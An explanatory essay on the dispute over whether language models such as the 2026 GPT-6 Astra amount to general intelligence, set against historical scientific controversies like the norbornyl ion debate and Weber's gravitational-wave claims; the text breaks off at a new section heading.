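# Why disputes over whether language models are progress toward general intelligence resist closure

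## What exactly is in dispute, and who holds which view?

Since at least 2023, computer scientists, philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued over whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are already generally intelligent, are a step toward general intelligence, or are a dead end. The heads of companies that build the models or sell the chips they run on have also taken part. The argument has continued even as the models have become far stronger.

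A *language model* is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose settings a computer adjusts example by example. It learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or a missing one. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) defines the term roughly this way. Developers then usually train the network further to follow instructions, reason at length before answering, and use tools such as a web browser. This further training matters for the dispute because some objections to language models apply only to plain text prediction.

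A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks are exams in mathematics, science or programming. Others are more like games. In ARC-AGI-3, which Henry, Wexler and colleagues introduced in a 2026 paper of the same name, the player enters an unfamiliar turn-based world without instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. Researchers commonly run a model through a battery of such tests and, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes, take the results as evidence for or against "general" intelligence.

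*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means machine intelligence as broad as a human's, but any more exact definition is contested. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs ARC-AGI-3, instead requires the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine that could do most paid work only after training on far more examples than any person needs would meet OpenAI's definition but not the foundation's.

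### GPT-6 Astra and "the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released the language model GPT-6 Astra. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a system that operates ordinary desktop software, finds unknown security flaws and contributes to mathematics. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between primes had been that infinitely many pairs lie at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that figure to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. The model also scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 under one of two test set-ups.

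OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at a press briefing that day. Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra fits the definition. He hedged often, and Siegler (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* as saying that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing" and that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When someone asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the ..."

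Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (2026). In March he had pointed to the success of OpenClaw, a program that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. On a recent earnings call, though, he had dismissed AGI as a senseless milestone. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

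Two experts dissented within days in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, granted that Astra may have remarkable new abilities but did not think it had achieved AGI, because no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. Walsh expects Astra to fail at something, but Johnson's objection would stand even if it never did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

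### Three claims that people run together

The dispute over whether "AGI is here" involves at least three claims: that language models already are AGI, that they are progress toward it, and that they are a dead end. Walsh's scepticism about Astra is compatible with thinking either that next year's model will be AGI or that no language model ever will be. "Progress" can mean that continuing the same approach will eventually produce AGI, or only that language models contain some part that AGI will need.

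**Language models are already AGI.** Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University took this position in a 2023 essay. They argued that the models of the day could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas still defends the view, and Musser describes his current argument in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because a person could ask them about anything. He grants that predicting the next word is a single task, but he considers it a special one because doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. On this view, AGI arrived years ago at a low level and has been improving since, so Astra doesn't mark a threshold.

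Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks reached the same conclusion in *Nature* in February 2026 with a more demanding argument. That argument has drawn the most careful replies and is discussed more fully below.

**Language models are progress toward AGI, with reservations.** François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks and co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill rather than intelligence. Developers can raise a system's skill at a task with enough training data, so a high score doesn't necessarily show a general ability to reason. Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. During its 2025 contest, the foundation still stated on its website that "AGI remains unsolved" and that new ideas were needed.

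Astra changed the ARC Prize foundation's view somewhat. Its post *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which Chollet reviewed, calls the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a step-function change. The post also says the foundation had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people to find their way through an unfamiliar game, but Astra needed fewer than the median tested person on 96% of levels. The foundation still declines to call the model AGI because the benchmark's games are small and deterministic with closed-ended goals, unlike the world. It had already said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

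**Language models are a dead end.** The best-known holders of this view made their case in 2025 or earlier, before Astra, and they do not all mean the same thing by it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has called language models an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. He argues that predicting words gives a system no dependable model of the physical world and no way to plan by working out what its actions would cause. He wants machines that learn such models from video and other sensory data. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward for results), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models imitate what people say, whereas an intelligent agent learns from the results of its actions. Sutton says language models have no goal in the world and do not keep learning from experience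 while in use.

Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton both think that human-level machines are possible but that the field is pursuing them the wrong way. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in their book *The AI Con* (2025), doubt that there is a coherent goal to pursue. In their view, "AI" is largely a marketing label, general intelligence is an ill-defined idea with an ugly history in intelligence testing, and a language model produces strings of words that have meaning only because readers supply it. Better performance challenges LeCun and Sutton's position, because they name abilities they expect language models to lack, but it does very little to challenge Bender and Hanna's.

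### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego wrote *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Their fields span philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their argument at length, and Erika Johnson, writing for the university, lays out its stages.

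They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They assume that humans meet this definition, and set aside the view that nobody does. They then reject requirements that no person could meet, such as being free of error or mastering every subject. They also don't require a machine to work the way a brain does, or to be better than people, which would be superintelligence.

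People infer that others understand from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues ask for the same procedure with machines. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whichever hypothesis best accounts for the evidence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest covers literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, another group at their university found that people in a Turing test judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which hardly any human achieves. Chen and colleagues argued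 that the leading models of early 2026 had reached the lower two tiers, and that this is already more than anyone requires before accepting that another person is intelligent.

Critics raise ten objections. Some say that language models are parrots recombining their training text, lack a model of the world, understand only words, have no body, agency, or sense of self, need far too much data, and "hallucinate" (state falsehoods with confidence). Others say that the models fall short of what industry needs to make money, or that their intelligence is too alien to count. Several replies point to a being who has the alleged defect but whom everyone would still call intelligent. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. A chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. People have false memories and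 assert them confidently. The Oracle of Delphi spoke only when asked a question. The reply about world models is instead that a system has one if it can correctly predict what would happen under different circumstances.

Readers at Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, challenged these answers individually. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence involves forming new goals in novel situations and pursuing them adaptively, and objected that Chen and colleagues use the Oracle example merely to assert the contrary. Daniel Story saw a tension in their reply about bodies, since they define general intelligence by what humans can do but call it anthropocentric to require the human abilities that involve movement. Their view that motor control is separable from intelligence would resolve the tension, but it depends on a prior decision about which abilities are cognitive. Elisa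 Freschi objected that the chess comparison hides the scale of the difference. An infant learns a language from a tiny fraction of the text that a model consumes, which suggests to Freschi that the infant recognises a pattern while the model relies on volume.

### Replies to the inference from behaviour

The more serious replies attack the method and leave the ten objections alone. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, began with an old thought experiment. A big enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible typed question, would behave exactly like an intelligent person but have no intelligence. He concluded that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter. The method is an inference to the best explanation, and Maudlin argued that such an inference must take account of everything known, including how a system produces its answers. A shopper can tell real fruit at a glance in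 an ordinary grocery, but should stop trusting the glance after learning that skilled forgers supply the store. Maudlin therefore considers it sound reasoning, not bias, to treat a human and a computer differently.

The principle seems right, but how much it undermines the conclusion depends on how closely a language model resembles the table, and that comparison has weakened. A table can return only what somebody put into it, and nobody knew the bound of 186 on prime gaps beforehand. This removes the simplest rival explanation of what Astra does, though it does not show that Astra is intelligent.

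Alfredo Vannacci made a related point in a letter that *Nature* printed in April. Chen and colleagues treat human minds and language models as black boxes and compare their outputs. In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) calls this symmetry fictitious because the concept of intelligence comes from the human case, where no other explanation of the behaviour is available. Language models' behaviour does have another explanation, since engineers built them and they work by a known principle, the statistical optimization of word prediction. Vannacci concludes that establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that this mechanism cannot fully explain.

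That condition looks too strong. If neuroscientists completely explained human thought in terms of neurons, nobody would conclude that humans had never been intelligent. People also disagree about how much the known principle explains. Bergen, one of the four, told Erika Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" and that a detailed account of how the abilities emerged is missing. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, answer that all computational systems behave in ways people cannot fully predict, and that experts understand the computational properties of these networks perfectly well. The two sides mean different things by understanding, since someone can know the rule by which a network learned without knowing what it learned.

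A third objection accepts behaviour as the right evidence but holds that these tests sample too little of it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, Marcus accuses Chen and colleagues of confusing high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a reason why a system might have one without the other. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Mitchell writes that one skill often predicts ability at similar skills in people, but not in AI systems. This bears directly on the tiers. An olympiad medal is good evidence of a teenager's general competence because teenagers who have one of these abilities tend to have the others, but somebody has to check separately whether the same is true of a machine. OpenAI's own results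 for Astra are uneven, with 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, although it is hard to know how uneven without human scores on both.

Critics of language models mostly accept the reported results, but the two sides still disagree about what the machines are. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, the preprint version of the reply by Marcus's group, lists strong benchmark scores, fluency across many fields and, in some cases, correct solutions to open problems in mathematics, and still calls the talk of AGI greatly exaggerated. The ARC Prize Foundation certified that Astra learned its games in fewer moves than people did, but declined to call it AGI. Some questions of fact remain open, including the one about Walsh's eight-year-old, but these critics dispute the evidence less than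 the physicist Joseph Weber's critics did. After Weber announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves, his critics came to doubt that his instrument had picked up anything.

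## How do scientific disputes end?

Physicists stopped arguing about Weber's signals in the 1970s, but scholars of science disagreed for decades about why. Other disputes have ended by vote, by law, or when the people who cared about them died. More than thirty scholars compared such endings in the Hastings Project from 1978 to 1982, and Engelhardt and Caplan published the results in *Scientific controversies* (1987). The philosophers Ernan McMullin and Tom Beauchamp each contributed a classification of these endings.

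### Kinds of ending

McMullin defines a scientific controversy as a sustained public disagreement in which substantial parts of the scientific community see merit on both sides. Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, quotes McMullin's point that a controversy is a historical event, with a place and a date, and more than an abstract relation between evidence and a hypothesis. So a badly supported theory that nobody defends is not controversial, and a question can stop being controversial without any change in the evidence.

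McMullin also sorts controversies by subject. They can concern facts, theories or principles (which methods to trust, what sorts of thing exist), and mixed controversies also involve politics or morality. Vallverdú considers controversies about principles the hardest to resolve, but objects that the kinds seldom occur separately. The dispute over language models supports this objection. Whether an eight-year-old can do something trivial that Astra cannot is a question of fact, while Maudlin's doubt that behaviour alone can establish intelligence concerns principle. The companies taking part also have a financial stake in the answer.

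Some disagreements are about what to work on. Fischer (2026), in *Scientific Promise*, distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it, and cites the philosopher Eli Lichtenstein's reading of Copernicus. On that reading, Copernicus took up the sun-centred system while it was still incomplete because he judged that more work on the Earth-centred system was unlikely to make it both simpler and more accurate, and that a fresh start might do better. LeCun's description of language models as an "off-ramp" is a similar judgment. It concerns what further work would produce, so today's test scores are only indirect evidence for or against it.

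McMullin distinguishes three ways a scientific dispute can end. In a *resolution*, the parties come to accept the same evidence and arguments. In an *imposed closure*, something else ends the dispute, such as a law, a vote or a funding decision. McMullin calls this "closure", but most writers use that word for any end to a dispute. In an *abandonment*, the participants lose interest or die before the question is answered.

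When an authority imposes an end to a dispute, the dispute can reopen without any new evidence. In the late nineteenth century, European governments that drew revenue from sugar began banning saccharin on the grounds that it upset digestion. According to Vallverdú, all of them allowed it again during both world wars, when sugar was scarce, and prohibition returned between the wars. These changes in policy depended much more on the supply of sugar than on toxicology.

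Beauchamp (1987), in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, treats closure as an outcome, whatever process leads to it, and notes that a controversy can terminate short of the truth. Beauchamp's five senses of the word fit McMullin's three endings fairly well:

| Beauchamp's sense | How the dispute stops | Example | McMullin's ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument | The parties accept an argument or result as correct | Physicists repeated a measurement of the electron's magnetism until they agreed on a value that contradicted their theory | Resolution |
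| Consensus | The parties agree that the evidence is good enough, though no single argument is decisive | Geologists around 1840 agreed to assign some puzzling rocks in Devon to a period of their own | Usually resolution |
| Procedural | A procedure that somebody set up for the purpose delivers a verdict | The members of the American Psychiatric Association voted in 1974 on whether to keep homosexuality off the list of mental disorders | Imposed closure |
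| Natural death | Researchers move on to other problems | The anatomists Cajal and Golgi died still disagreeing about whether nerve cells are separate | Abandonment |
| Negotiation | The parties strike a bargain | The US Congress in 1977 kept saccharin on sale, but with a cancer warning | Imposed closure |

Consensus is hard to classify. People can agree because the evidence has persuaded them or because of beliefs they brought from outside the dispute, and only the first is a resolution. The psychiatrists' vote fixed what the official manual would say, but it didn't end the disagreement. Engelhardt and Caplan's book, published thirteen years later, still has chapters by both Robert Spitzer, who had drafted the change, and Irving Bieber, who had opposed it. If an organisation voted to declare AGI achieved, the disagreement would probably continue in the same way.

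### Evidence or negotiation?

Calling the end of a dispute a resolution assumes that evidence can end it, but the sociologist Harry Collins doubts that evidence can do so alone. He describes a circle, the *experimenters' regress*, in which scientists need a good instrument to get the right result but need to know the right result to tell whether the instrument is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), Collins thinks that scientists break the circle by negotiating among themselves, and that their careers, their other commitments and the usefulness of a result for future work all influence the outcome.

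Andrew Pickering reached a similar view by studying particle physics. In the 1970s physicists came to accept the weak neutral current, a type of interaction between particles. Pickering argues that they accepted it because they "could see how to ply their trade more profitably" in a world where it was real. He also thinks scientific communities tend to reject data that conflict with their commitments, and to adjust their techniques until they detect what they expect.

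Allan Franklin, a physicist who turned to the history of experiments, replies that experimenters have good reasons to trust a result. They can calibrate an instrument by feeding it a signal whose value they already know. They can interfere with the object and check that the reading changes as it should, as when a biologist injects fluid into a cell under a microscope. They can look for the same thing with a different type of instrument, which would have different faults. They can also eliminate rival explanations, as the scientists who reported electric discharges in Saturn's rings did by ruling out lightning, dust and defects in the spacecraft's data link. Franklin grants that none of these strategies guarantees a correct result and that no rule fixes how many are enough, but he holds that a community can still make a reasoned judgment.

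The historian Peter Galison similarly says that an experiment ends when the experimenters believe they have a result that would stand up in court. But he leaves more room for prior belief. Einstein and de Haas stopped looking for errors in their measurement of the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation, once they got 1, the value their theory predicted. Many other physicists then repeated the measurement and settled on a different value.

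Pickering and Franklin disagree about an experiment in which the physicist Giacomo Morpurgo looked for free quarks, which would carry one-third or two-thirds of the electron's charge. At first his apparatus showed charges of every size. After he moved two metal plates further apart, it showed only whole units of charge, and he concluded that the apparatus now worked and that he had no evidence of free quarks. Pickering argues that Morpurgo adjusted the apparatus and his understanding of it until the results agreed with one of the theories he was willing to accept. Franklin points out that experiments since Robert Millikan's, early in the twentieth century, had strongly supported whole units of charge, so Morpurgo had reason to distrust the first readings whichever theory of quarks he preferred. Franklin seems to be right about this case, but his argument needs an established result to check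 the instrument against, and somebody measuring a new kind of thing may not have one.

The two camps are closer than they used to be. Franklin and Collins (2016), in *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement*, write that nobody can now believe that the acceptance of scientific results has no social component. They still disagree about historical method and about what particular scientists were trying to do. Kennefick (2014), in *Relativistic Lighthouses*, studied how observations of a pulsar helped to convince physicists that gravitational waves exist, and found no way to decide between Collins and Franklin from that case. If Franklin is right, better tests should gradually end the argument over language models, whereas on Collins's view people would also have to agree to trust the tests, which the tests alone could not bring about.

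### Decades of argument about one ion

A dispute in organic chemistry shows that resolution can be slow even when everyone accepts the original data. In 1949 Saul Winstein and Daniel Trifan experimented on norbornyl compounds, whose carbon atoms form a small rigid cage. They attached a group of atoms that readily breaks away in solution, leaving a positively charged ion for other molecules to attack. The group can sit on the more exposed side of the cage (*exo*) or the more sheltered side (*endo*). According to a summary by the Denmark Group (2025), a chemistry laboratory at the University of Illinois, the exo compound reacted 350 times as fast as the endo compound. The product was almost entirely exo, and it contained equal amounts of both mirror-image forms even when the starting material had an excess of one.

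Winstein proposed that a pair of electrons from a nearby bond helps push the exo group out and ends up shared among three carbon atoms. A classical bond joins only two atoms, so chemists called the ion *non-classical*. The endo group is badly placed for this push, which would explain the difference in speed. The shared-electron ion is also symmetrical, which would explain the even mixture of mirror images.

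In 1961 Herbert Brown, a future Nobel laureate, told the London Chemical Society that chemists were invoking such ions without their usual care. He preferred an explanation with two ordinary ions, mirror images of each other, that rapidly change into one another. As the science writer Mark Peplow explains, Brown attributed the difference in speed to crowding within the molecule. His explanation accounted for the same observations, and the dispute, which he called a "holy war", lasted more than twenty years.

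Goodwin's *Resolving a Controversy* traces much of the delay to how organic chemists explain things. They compare a molecule with a simpler one that lacks some feature, and attribute the difference in behaviour to that feature. In a complicated molecule, the effect of each feature depends on the rest of the structure, so chemists often cannot calculate the combined effect in advance. Deciding how much of the factor of 350 came from crowding required a suitable comparison molecule, and the two sides never agreed on one. Readers of Chen and colleagues can likewise accept that a model performs at the level of an olympiad medallist and still disagree about whether a human medallist is the right comparison.

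Other kinds of measurement eventually changed most chemists' minds. George Olah and others used nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals the surroundings of individual atoms, and by the 1980s this work had persuaded nearly everyone except Brown. Much of the new evidence came from ions in conditions unlike those of the original reactions, so Brown could say, with some reason, that it did not settle the original case. But his general complaint about non-classical ions applied to fewer and fewer cases. Chemists never found one decisive experiment, and Goodwin concludes that they got past the controversy by "draining it of its significance".

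The most direct evidence arrived long after most people had stopped arguing. Yirka (2013), in *German scientists solve nonclassical 2-norbornyl carbocation structure*, reported that chemists had determined the ion's structure in a crystal, 64 years after Winstein's proposal. Brown's defenders could still suggest that a solvent would favour the classical form. UCLA's *Houk's group writes final chapter of Winstein's Norbornyl saga* describes later work on the ion in solution, which also supported Winstein.

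This dispute looks like a resolution with some abandonment. Collins could point out that no experiment forced Brown to give up, and that chemists moved on partly because the question had stopped mattering to their work. But it stopped mattering because several independent methods had shown that non-classical ions were real in other settings, and independent confirmation is one of Franklin's strategies.

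### When somebody still disagrees

The controversy closed despite Brown's resistance, and closure in general does not require unanimity. Rudwick (2016), in *Constructive Controversy and the Growth of Knowledge*, describes a dispute that began in the 1830s, when the geologist Henry De la Beche reported fossils typical of the Coal formation in much older rocks. If he was right, geologists could not rely on fossils to match formations from one region to another. After about eight years of argument, a core set of roughly a dozen leading geologists agreed on an answer that neither side had foreseen, a separate Devonian period. Two dissenters remained, and they also disagreed with each other.

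By McMullin's definition, a dispute stays live as long as a substantial part of the community sees merit on both sides. The number of supporters is a poor guide by itself, since a new idea may begin with very few. The MIT Press Reader's *Not Every Idea Deserves Equal Time* suggests that a view with less support than its rival can still merit attention if it deals better with some outstanding puzzle. By the 1980s, Brown's view had little left to offer chemists working on other problems. Harker uses the term "created controversy" for a dispute that only seems live to the public, because people outside the field suppose that experts are evenly divided when they overwhelmingly agree.

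The dispute over language models is still live by either standard. *Nature* has published both sides. Astra's uneven scores are awkward for proponents to explain, as is its new mathematics for those who think language models merely recombine text.

### Conditions for a resolution

Five conditions seem to make a resolution more likely. The ion debate shows that a dispute can lack one of them for years and still be resolved, but that the resolution takes considerably longer.

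1. **A shared question.** The parties need to be asking the same thing. Dascal, in *Epistemology, Controversies, and Pragmatics*, separates arguments whose root is a mistake that somebody can find from other kinds of polemic. In Vallverdú's summary, some of those others rest on attitudes or preferences, and they dissolve without anyone solving them.
2. **A trusted instrument.** Collins studied a type of laser that even an experienced physicist had great trouble building. Nobody ever argued about whether one was working, though, because a working one could vaporize concrete.
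3. **Open checking.** Outsiders must be able to repeat the work and examine the data. Physicists found out that Einstein and de Haas had stopped too early only because others repeated the measurement.
4. **Rival predictions.** The two sides must expect different observations somewhere. Winstein and Brown could both explain the factor of 350, so chemists had to look for situations where a single symmetrical ion and a rapidly switching pair would look different.
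5. **A recognised body of judges.** There has to be some group whose agreement the rest of the field will accept. De la Beche and his critics had about a dozen such people, and were among them themselves.

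## What did the gravitational wave dispute show about untested instruments?

When Joseph Weber began looking for gravitational waves, nobody had detected one, so he had no trusted instrument to check his own against. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts these waves as ripples in space that stretch and squeeze whatever they pass through. In an example from *Bars and Measures* (Bartusiak, 2000), waves from two black holes merging at the centre of our galaxy would change the length of a metre of metal on Earth by about a thousandth of the width of a proton.

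### Weber's bars

Weber was an engineer turned physicist at the University of Maryland. In 1960 he published a plan for detecting gravitational waves with a piezoelectric crystal, which produces a voltage when squeezed. A large enough crystal would have cost too much, so he and his colleagues attached crystals to a large cylinder of solid aluminium, which was cheap and vibrated well. A passing wave would squeeze and stretch the metal, leaving it vibrating like a struck gong. The bars he eventually used were five feet long, weighed about 3,100 pounds and rang at 1,660 hertz (vibrations per second), a frequency that physicists thought an exploding star might produce. Crystals fixed around the middle of each bar turned the vibrations into an electrical signal.

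Weber hung his bars in vacuum tanks to shield them from tremors, but heat still kept the atoms in the metal jostling, and this alone changed a bar's length by almost as much as he expected a wave to. He therefore ran two bars at once, since random jostling would seldom disturb both at the same moment. After a car ran into his laboratory and set off a huge pulse, he realised that the bars also had to be far apart. He kept one in Maryland and the other 700 miles away at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, connected by telephone line. The equipment recorded a coincidence if both signals crossed a threshold within 0.44 seconds of each other.

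Some coincidences happen by chance, and Weber found a way to estimate how many. He delayed the signal from one bar before comparing it with the other. A delay doesn't change the average number of chance coincidences, but it separates the two pulses from a single wave. If the count is higher without a delay than with one, the surplus, or *zero-delay excess*, should represent real events. Weber's count fell when he inserted a delay.

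In June 1969 he told a conference in Cincinnati that the two bars had registered 17 significant events at the same time over 81 days, and the audience applauded. The following year he reported 311 coincidences in seven months. According to *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*, a history by the American Physical Society (APS), most of these seemed to come from the direction of the galaxy's centre.

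Weber reported events at about 1,000 times the rate physicists expected from calculations based on general relativity, according to Franklin (2010) in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*. That rate would have required a sky full of nearby events on the scale of supernovae. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated that, at that rate, the universe would turn all its energy into gravitational waves within about 50 million years. Weber's events also peaked once every 24 hours, which was odd because the Earth doesn't block gravitational waves. A source at the galaxy's centre should have produced one peak when it was overhead and another when it was underfoot. The 24-hour pattern later disappeared from his data.

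Weber suggested that his bars might be more sensitive than anyone supposed, perhaps because the metal stored energy that a weak wave could release. Ronald Drever's group in Glasgow tested this on their own bar. For two months they fed it pulses too small to detect, and none grew large enough to see. They also sent in trains of five larger pulses. If the first pulse had released stored energy, it should have come out bigger than the last, but the heights hardly changed.

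### How Weber lost his credibility

At least ten groups had planned or started similar searches within a year of Weber's 1969 announcement. William Fairbank of Stanford explained the appeal in a 1972 interview with Harry Collins, which Cardiff University has put online. He said an antenna good enough to detect the waves that theory predicted would pick up Weber's much stronger ones very clearly. Six experiments reported results in the next few years, and none found Weber's waves.

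Garwin and James Levine of IBM ran one of the six. Time's *Science* column reported that their detector was at least as sensitive as Weber's, but Weber considered it among the least sensitive of the nine then operating, because its bar had a tenth of the mass of his smallest. Garwin and Levine also examined Weber's own evidence, and this did him more damage than their negative result. Garwin listed the problems in a December 1974 letter, published with Weber's reply in Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged*.

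The first was a programming error that David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found the year before. Weber's program divided the data into records of 1,000 slots, each a tenth of a second long. If one bar crossed its threshold in the first or last slot of a record, the program paired that event with the next one from the other bar, however much later it came, and counted the two as simultaneous. This error alone had created nearly all of the supposedly real coincidences on a tape Douglass had that covered four days.

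Levine then simulated Weber's equipment. Its electronic filter spread out each pulse, so real waves should have produced an excess across several neighbouring delays, but Weber had published an excess confined to a single tenth of a second. Garwin concluded that gravitational waves could not have caused these data.

Weber also compared data taken four hours apart by mistake. He had reported at several meetings an excess of coincidences of 2.6 standard deviations between a Maryland bar and Douglass's bar in Rochester. Chance alone produces an excess that large less than once in a hundred tries. But one laboratory had recorded its times in Eastern Daylight Time and the other in Greenwich Mean Time. A gravitational wave would have reached both bars almost simultaneously, so it could not have caused the excess.

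Levine also showed how an honest experimenter could find a signal in random numbers. Weber had said that when his group failed to find an excess, "we try harder". Levine generated two streams of random numbers, cut them into 40 segments, and tried three thresholds for each stream. For every segment he kept whichever of the nine combinations gave the largest excess at zero delay. The combined segments showed an excess of six standard deviations.

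Weber replied that he had corrected the programming error within a week and that his data still showed about eight events a day. He said two of the laboratories that checked his tape had made larger mistakes than his own. He had never published the comparison with Rochester as a positive result, he added, and correcting the clocks made the excess even bigger. In his view, computing errors had been "an important factor in the politics but not in the physics". He also pointed out that a group in Munich and Frascati had seen a significant number of coincidences. His replies convinced few physicists, and by 1975 almost none still believed he had detected gravitational waves.

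### The experimenters' regress

Collins interviewed the physicists while the dispute was going on, and it became his main example of the experimenters' regress. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector.
2. A good detector is one that gives the correct result, and there is no other agreed test.
3. The correct result depends on whether detectable waves reach the Earth.
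4. So physicists must know the answer before they can recognise a good detector, and must have a good detector before they can know the answer.
5. Experimental results therefore cannot end the dispute by themselves, and something else has to.

If the waves were real, the six experiments that failed to detect them were poor ones; otherwise, Weber's was. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's chapter, notes that Weber criticised all six and that other critics of Weber found fault with five of them. The detectors differed in materials, electronics and frequency, so someone determined to believe Weber could have concluded that the waves existed only near the frequency of his bars.

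When Collins asked physicists whose results they trusted, they mentioned a university's size and prestige, whether somebody worked in industry, and even nationality. He infers that they had no scientific criteria that could decide the matter. Feiten objects that this doesn't follow, since people can use poor criteria when better ones exist.

In Collins's account, a change in how physicists wrote about their results ended the dispute. A physicist who got a negative result could attribute it to an absence of waves or to a lack of skill, and the early papers left both possibilities open. Collins writes in *Paper 2*, a note on one of his articles, that Garwin published the first unambivalent rejection and seemed to trigger others. A member of the leading critic's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting a negative result "would have just sunk without trace". The group wanted a result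 firm enough to end the argument.

The obvious way out of the circle is to reject step 2 and calibrate the detector. Some of Weber's critics did this by giving their bars small electrical pushes, and they persuaded Weber to do the same. The tests suggested that the critics' detectors were at least as good as his. Collins replies that calibration works only if the substitute signal affects the instrument as a real one would. An electrical pulse pushes on one end of a bar, whereas a gravitational wave acts on all of it. One physicist raised this objection at the time and tried using the gravity of a small rotating bar instead. Collins, in *Paper 3*, adds that Weber could have rejected that too, because the pull of a nearby object is not a wave. He thinks Weber could have held out longer if he had refused the electrical test.

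### Franklin's reply

Allan Franklin thinks the physicists made a reasoned judgment, and much of his case consists of checks they could make without knowing whether the waves were real. The critics exchanged data and analysis programs so that they could catch one another's mistakes. They also checked whether their method of analysis was hiding the waves. Most of them used a linear algorithm, while Weber preferred a nonlinear one that tracked changes in the bar's energy. They reanalysed their own data with Weber's algorithm and still found nothing.

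The calibration results also counted against Weber. The critics could detect pulses of known energy in their own bars, but according to Franklin, Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his algorithm.

Weber conceded that the linear algorithm was better for short pulses, but he argued that gravitational waves must not be short pulses, because his own algorithm found more of them. He explained that a single disturbance could push the bar over its threshold several times, which his algorithm would count as several coincidences and the linear one would count as one. Weber was working out what the waves were like by assuming that his detector worked, as the regress would lead one to expect. But his argument committed him to longer pulses, which other people could look for. Drever looked and found none. Levine pointed out that random noise would multiply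 in the same way as a signal, so the repeated counting gave Weber no advantage.

In 1978, Peter Kafka and L. Schnupp published what may have been the fairest test. They had made their experiment as similar to Weber's as possible, and they tried both the linear algorithm and a close approximation to Weber's algorithm. They found no sign of a gravitational wave with either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article sets out this reply and adds Weber's own mistakes: the programming error, the possible selection of favourable data, and the four-hour gap. The gap seems especially telling because it was an accidental calibration with a known answer. No wave could have set off both bars, yet Weber's analysis found an excess. One such excess could be luck, but Weber reported an even larger one after correcting the clocks. An effect that appears whether or not the data line up looks more like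 Levine's random numbers than like a wave.

### Is the regress anything new?

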